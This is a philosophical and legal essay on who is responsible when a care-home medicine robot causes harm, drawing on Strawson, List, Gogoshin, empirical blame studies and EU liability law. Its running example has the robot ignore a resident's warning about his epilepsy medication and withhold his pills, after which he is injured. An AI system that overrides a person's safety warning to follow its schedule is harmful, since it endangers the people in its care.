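*Alignment Is Not Enough* proposes a more practical response. It compares seven governance frameworks and finds that they treat every encounter between people and AI as the use of a tool. It recommends "relational impact assessments" and graduated moral consideration, without claiming that current systems are conscious. The care home could use such an assessment before buying the robot to consider whom the residents might stop greeting. But the assessors would count the woman's isolation as a harm only if they already thought her neighbours owed her something they don't owe the robot.

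## Who is responsible when a robot acts

One evening the medicine robot withholds a correct cup of pills because the pharmacy has changed the format of its labels. The resident warns the robot that he has epilepsy and needs the pills, but it says good night and moves on to the next door. During the night he has a seizure, falls and breaks his wrist. When his daughter asks who is responsible, she might mean what caused the injury, who has to answer for it, who deserves blame, or who owes her father compensation.

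The person who causes damage, the person who must answer for it and the person who deserves blame are often not the same. If a toddler knocks a neighbour's vase off a shelf, the toddler caused the damage, but his mother answers for it and probably pays. Nobody deserves blame if she was watching him as closely as anyone could.

Both accounts of social status allow that the robot helped cause the injury, since even a burst pipe can injure people. The robot did harm by failing to hand over the pills. The corridor's cat also failed to hand them over, but nobody counts it as a cause, because the home had given the job to the robot. A relationalist can fairly say that social roles affect which omissions people treat as causes. But having such a role doesn't make something a participant, since a smoke alarm has one too, and its failure to sound during a fire can be a cause of death.

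Answering for the injury means explaining it, listening to objections and responding to them. On the strict relational account, the residents could make the robot the one who owes an explanation by taking their complaints to it, but they couldn't make it able to give one. The rule version can at most supply a record. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) describes Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka's proposal for an "ethical black box", which would continuously store a robot's sensor readings and internal states, like a flight recorder. An investigator could use it to find out why the gripper stayed shut, but then a human being would be answering for the robot. On the intentional account, the trained version could do some of the answering itself if it acted for a reason and can take objections to that reason into account.

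Paying compensation depends more on having money than on having a mind. Neither version of the robot owns anything, so neither can pay. If a law gave robots their own funds, even the rule version could owe the resident compensation, as a company can.

The accounts disagree most sharply about blame. On the strict relational account, the robot deserves blame if blaming it is part of how people on the corridor relate to it as a participant. On the intentional account, it deserves blame only if it decided to ignore the warning, so the rule version can't deserve blame because it could not take in the warning.

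### The responsibility gap

Traditionally, a machine's manufacturer or operator is responsible for what it does. Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that neither can be morally responsible or liable for what a learning machine does, because nobody can in principle predict its behavior. He thought society must either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap.

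Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. In a passage that List quotes, he says that we can hold the officer who ordered a weapon's use responsible only if we accept that officers will sometimes be wholly responsible for things they did not control. The machine can't be held responsible instead, because nobody can punish a machine. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unfair either to the victims or to the officer. The manager of the care home could also object to being held responsible for something they did not control.

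The Gradient's essay on punishing robots argues that responsibility doesn't depend on punishment. On this view, a future military robot could deserve blame even though it couldn't feel pain. Whether anyone should then punish it depends on why we punish people. There would be no reason to if the aim is to make wrongdoers suffer, but there might be if the aim is to change what they do next.

Matthias also assumes that people aren't responsible for what they couldn't predict, but List rightly doubts that unpredictability alone excuses anyone. A man who lets a strange dog loose in a playground is to blame if it bites, because he released it without knowing what it would do. Avila Negri (2021), in *Robot as Legal Person*, adds that unpredictable results don't show that a machine is autonomous, since machines under direct human control produce them too.

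A genuine gap is therefore rarer than Matthias suggests. List adopts Johannes Himmelreich's definition, on which a gap occurs when three conditions hold: an entity that can act, but that nobody regards as responsible, does something; no one else is fully responsible for it; and a normal human being who had done the same thing would have been responsible.

If the resident had said nothing about the labels, a careful nurse might also have held back a cup that didn't match the record, and few people would blame her. The injury would then be bad luck, with no blame left to assign. But the resident did give a warning, and a nurse who heard it and walked on would be to blame. If the rule version did this, the home is an obvious candidate for blame, because pharmacies do change their labels and the manager could have known that this robot can't listen. A responsibility gap is possible only with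 the trained version, and only if everyone took proper care. Often there will instead be too many candidates for blame. The pharmacy may have told nobody about the new labels, the home may have left no nurse within call, and the manufacturer may have trained the robot to give too much weight to its schedule.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four responsibility gaps and say that Matthias was concerned with only one, the culpability gap, in which no human deserves blame. The other three are gaps in moral accountability, public accountability, and active responsibility, which concerns people's duty to prevent harm. Closing one gap does not necessarily close the others, so the home could compensate the resident and sack its manager even if nobody could tell the resident why the robot moved on or stop it from doing so again.

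### Blame and the participant attitude

P. F. Strawson's lecture *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) is the source of much later thinking about blame. He observed that it hurts as much when someone treads on your hand by accident as when he does it out of contempt, but you will resent him only for the contempt. Resentment, gratitude and forgiveness are responses to the good or ill will people show each other. They belong to what Strawson called the participant attitude, that of someone involved in a relationship. He contrasted it with the objective attitude, in which one sees a person as someone to manage, treat or train.

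On his view, holding each other responsible is part of living together. People resent others without first proving that they are responsible, and the practice as a whole needs no justification from outside. This seems to favour the relational account. The residents who tell off the robot are already treating it as a participant, and no engineer could show that they must first justify doing so.

But Strawson also described when people give up the participant attitude. A plea that the nurse didn't know about the labels, or that someone pushed her, excuses her action. Other pleas exempt the agent altogether. People may deeply love a small child, or someone whose mental illness rules out ordinary relationships, but they don't resent either as they would most adults.

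A relationalist can correctly reply that these exemptions are part of the practice, but the practice makes them depend on what the exempt person can do. If the residents followed it consistently, they would have to ask about the robot, as they do about a child, whether it can understand and meet a demand for consideration. Strawson's relationships therefore don't replace capacities as the basis of blame, because people in those relationships look for capacities when they decide whom to blame.

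By this standard, the rule version is exempt, and a resident who swears at it is doing much the same as someone who swears at a car that won't start. The trained version is a harder case. If it understood the warning and ranked its schedule above the resident's safety, it did what people resent in a nurse who walks on, but ranking outcomes in the wrong order may not amount to ill will or disregard. Strawson thought that parents move gradually from the objective attitude to the participant one as a child grows up, going back and forth along the way. Perhaps the trained version also calls for something between the two attitudes.

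### Whether a well-behaved robot qualifies

Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, starts from Strawson's method and reaches a conclusion more favourable to robots. Gogoshin argues that if responsible agents are the proper targets of praise and blame, we should look at what people actually respond to when they praise and blame.

1. Blame and praise attach a sting or a pleasure to what someone did, and so shape what he does next.
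2. People can't observe each other's reasons. They seldom ask why someone behaved well, and when someone behaves badly, the reasons he gives are often made up afterwards.
3. So the practices track, and cultivate, a capacity to behave reliably as moral norms require.
4. A robot that could behave this way would have the capacity in question. It would be a responsible agent and a member of the moral community.

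In Gogoshin's example, a man promises to help a friend move house but stays in a sports bar to watch the end of a match. The friend's resentment gives the man a motive to behave better, but the promise was worth keeping whether or not anyone resented him. On this view, blame trains people much as engineers might train a machine. Gogoshin also cites a minimal conception of morality from another essay by Strawson, in which morality is the rules that people must generally observe for a society to exist. A robot can help maintain such rules whatever its motives.

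One merit of the argument is that it concerns real blame, not an idealised version of it. But step 3 doesn't follow just because reasons are hard to see. Illnesses are hard to see too, and doctors still look for them. Even children protest that they didn't do something on purpose, and people often accept the excuse. Gogoshin says that motives matter mainly when people decide on a punishment, but people who learn that a stranger trod on their hand by accident usually stop resenting him long before anyone mentions punishment.

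Gogoshin also accepts that adults who consistently break moral norms lack the capacity for responsible agency, even though others treat them as responsible. On this view, the worst bully on the staff would be less responsible than a kind nurse who loses her temper once. Hardly anyone blames people that way, which is a serious problem for a theory whose evidence is how people blame.

Gogoshin acknowledges limits to the proposal and leaves to others the question of whether engineers can program moral norms. Robots can't be hurt by blame, and they can't feel guilty or receive forgiveness in any full sense. Blaming them could therefore create what Gogoshin calls a "blame vacuum" and lead people to look for scapegoats. Gogoshin responds by distinguishing being responsible from being someone it makes sense to actively blame. For the remaining harm, Gogoshin proposes "alternative accountability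 structures", institutions that would take responsibility on behalf of wrongdoers who can't and look after their victims. These institutions would also help people whose addiction or poverty has damaged their ability to make amends. Robots might learn from people's disapproval if engineers used it as a signal in training.

So even if the argument succeeds, the robot would join the moral community, but people may have no reason to blame it. This status is close to weak social subjecthood, and it gives the resident's daughter very little of what she wanted.

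### The comparison with companies

In 1987 a passenger ferry, the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, sank in the English Channel, and almost two hundred people died. List recounts that an inquiry found sloppiness throughout the ferry company, but nobody was held legally responsible to a degree that seemed adequate. The philosopher Philip Pettit uses the disaster to argue that a company can itself be responsible, over and above its managers and staff. If he is right, a responsible agent need not be human.

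*Group Agency* (List and Pettit, 2011) sets three conditions for holding a group responsible, and *Artificial agents among us* (Laukyte, 2017) applies them to artificial agents.

- The agent faces a morally significant choice, in which it could do something good or bad, right or wrong.
- It has the capacity to judge that choice, including access to the relevant evidence.
- It has control over which option it takes.

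A ferry company can meet all three conditions. It can choose whether to pay for a warning light on the bridge, discuss safety at a board meeting, and act on the board's decision.

A robot can easily satisfy the condition about the choice, because it concerns the situation and not the robot's mind. Laukyte's example is a military robot that comes across a child soldier about to shoot at civilians. Whatever the robot does will matter morally, even if its program contains nothing about morality. The medicine robot was in a similar position when the resident warned it.

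Laukyte borrows an argument about groups to show that a robot can have control over what it does. A person's neurons don't take away her control over her actions, and a company's members don't take away the company's, so Laukyte concludes that a robot's designers don't take away the robot's. But designers aren't part of a robot in the way that neurons are part of a person or members are part of a company. List notices this difference and thinks it strengthens the case for the robot's control. A company's attitudes depend at every moment on those of its members, while a robot can go on working after its designers have all retired. He compares the designers to parents, who made their adult children what they are but aren't normally responsible for what those children do. This comparison fits less well when the manufacturer can still update, recall and switch off the robot, because parents don't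 have that kind of control over their adult children.

Laukyte admits that judgement is the hardest condition for a robot to meet. She suggests that robots could learn right behaviour by watching people, though she grants that they might not understand why it is right. She also points out that one can interpret a robot's behaviour as if it came from moral reasoning. Neither suggestion shows that a robot has judgement, since an apprentice who copies an honest shopkeeper may give the right change without having any view about cheating.

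The comparison with companies is least helpful here. List restates the conditions as moral agency, knowledge and control. He uses Pettit's word "conversable" for agents that can be challenged with moral reasons and can give reasons back. Companies are conversable because of the people in them, such as directors and the staff of complaints departments and ethics committees. When a ferry company considers whether it wronged its passengers, these people do the considering. List replies that it doesn't matter how an agent becomes conversable, and that a robot could do so by some other mechanism. It could, but companies provide no evidence of that, because every conversable company has conversable people in it. Companies show only that the responsible agent need not be an individual human being.

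Sanctions also work differently on robots than on companies. A fine costs a company's shareholders money and frightens its managers into changing their procedures. If a court fined a robot, the money would come from whoever had funded it, and the robot would have no stake in the loss unless someone had given it one.

Courts and regulators currently expect a company, not its software, to answer for what the software does. This doesn't rule out that a robot could someday answer for itself.

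List doesn't claim that any existing system is conversable. He proposes that regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems, or at least their legal representatives, are fit to bear responsibility. A round that includes epilepsy pills is plausibly such a setting, so the home or the manufacturer would have to accept full responsibility for what the robot does before its first evening. That would settle who answers to the daughter and who pays, but it wouldn't make the person who signed the agreement blameworthy for a refusal she could not have prevented.

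### Whom people blame

Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2012), in *Do people hold a humanoid robot morally accountable*, tested whether people blame a robot that treats them unfairly. Forty undergraduates each spent fifteen minutes with the humanoid robot Robovie and played a game for a $20 prize. Robovie wrongly judged that they had not done well enough to win. According to the University of Washington's *Robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield* (2012), the game was a scavenger hunt, and some participants accused Robovie of lying or cheating. In interviews afterwards, 26 of the 40 participants (65%) said that Robovie was at least partly to blame.

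Time reported that human operators in another room were controlling the robot. The students therefore blamed a machine that had decided nothing, rather than the people who had cheated them. A strict relationalist can still count the accusations as part of how the students related to Robovie, but they are poor evidence that the robot deserved blame. The students were also meeting an older robot for the first time, so their reactions don't show whom people would blame after a year with a robot.

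Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021) recruited 3,315 people in the United States for a larger study, *The Conflict Between People’s Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*. Each read about a harmful act by an AI program, a robot or a human in medicine or war. Some read that a human supervised the agent, and others that it was completely autonomous. All participants then rated the agent on a four-point scale from 0 to 3.

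| Average rating (0 to 3) | AI program or robot | Human being |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | 1.48 | 2.34 |
| Deserved punishment | 1.42 | 2.41 |
| Awareness of the act | 0.54 | 1.92 |

People wanted to punish the machines although they thought the machines were barely aware of what they had done. On a scale from −2 to 2, they tended to deny that punishing a machine would deter it (−0.75) or achieve retribution (−0.89). They also opposed letting machines own assets (−0.96), without which a machine can't pay damages. They were more inclined to agree that a machine could learn from its mistake (0.55).

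Whether people thought a machine could learn was unrelated to how much punishment they wanted (the correlation was −0.02). If people punished machines in order to correct them, those who thought a machine could learn should have wanted to punish it more. Punishing a machine in this study therefore doesn't look much like telling off someone who can take the criticism into account. People who expected deterrence or retribution to work did want more punishment, but most people wanted some whatever they expected.

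Lima and colleagues also found that people held completely autonomous machines slightly more responsible than supervised ones. When the machine was autonomous, people held its human supervisor less responsible and the manufacturer and other parties more responsible, so not all of the blame shifted to the machine. Still, a care home could reduce the blame on its staff by advertising its robot as fully autonomous. The study used written stories, and someone who gives a machine one point for punishment on a questionnaire may not resent it. A replication with a demographically representative sample of 244 people gave the same overall results.

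*Human preferences for cognitive and emotional capabilities in robots* (2025) didn't measure blame, but 16 of its participants, 19% of those whose comments the researchers analysed, worried about robots dealing with moral questions. Some said that an agent must be accountable for its moral decisions, and one concluded that those who can't be accountable shouldn't make any. This participant would prevent robots from making moral decisions, whereas many of Lima and colleagues' participants were willing to punish a robot afterwards.

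### Legal personhood and liability

In its 2017 resolution on robotics, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to explore eventually giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots the legal status of "electronic persons", responsible for repairing damage they cause. Under the resolution's criteria, as Avila Negri lists them, an intelligent robot exchanges data with its environment through sensors, learns from experience, has a physical body, adapts, and is not biologically alive. The trained version of the medicine robot could meet these criteria if it keeps learning at work, but the rule version fails them because it doesn't learn.

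According to *Who Wants to Grant Robots Rights?* (De Graaf, Hindriks and Hindriks, 2022), members of the Parliament were told before the vote that self-learning robots would make decisions that nobody could trace back to a human. A coalition of politicians, researchers, industry leaders and legal experts objected in an open letter. Avila Negri thinks the proposal confused two questions, because deciding who pays for damage doesn't require deciding whether the robot is a person. He also criticises its supporters for copying the model of the corporation as if it had no problems.

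Bertolini and Episcopo (2022), in *Robots and AI as Legal Subjects?*, explain how one could accept legal personhood for a robot without believing anything about its mind. What they call the ontological approach treats something as a legal subject because of what it is, and they find nothing in present robots that requires this. The functional approach grants legal personhood when it serves a purpose, such as keeping a sum of money separate to cover certain risks. They think such limited personhood could sometimes be useful.

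A court could then order payment from the medicine robot's own fund, even if the robot were the rule version and nobody on the corridor ever greeted it. Functional personhood is a conferred status, like a banknote's, and defenders of both accounts can accept it. A robot could have this status whether or not it takes part in social life. Lima and colleagues mention the risk that it could shield people from liability they deserve. A manufacturer might put a small sum into each robot's fund and refuse to pay anything beyond it.

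Bertolini and Episcopo argue that the law has no category between subject and object. Something either holds rights or is only the object of other people's rights, although a company can hold rights in one legal relation and be property in another. So the law has no equivalent of being *partly* a participant. A legislature would have to decide which rights and duties a robot has.

Criminal law has stricter requirements for responsibility. *‘Hard AI Crime’* (2024) argues that certain advanced AI agents could plausibly satisfy the physical and mental components of a crime. Culpability remains the obstacle, because it limits how much punishment a court may justly impose and because criminal responsibility requires the capacities of a moral agent.

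The European Union has so far kept liability with people and companies. Its new product liability directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers pay for injuries caused by a defect, even if no one was careless. Courts must consider how any ability to keep learning after the sale affects whether a product is defective. They may also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proving one excessively difficult and the injured person shows that a defect is likely. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate directive on fault-based claims involving AI, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

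If the new directive covers the medicine robot, the resident can claim against the manufacturer for his broken wrist by showing that a robot is defective if it ignores such a warning. If the home was careless, for instance because it knew about the new labels and told nobody, he may also have a claim against it under national law.
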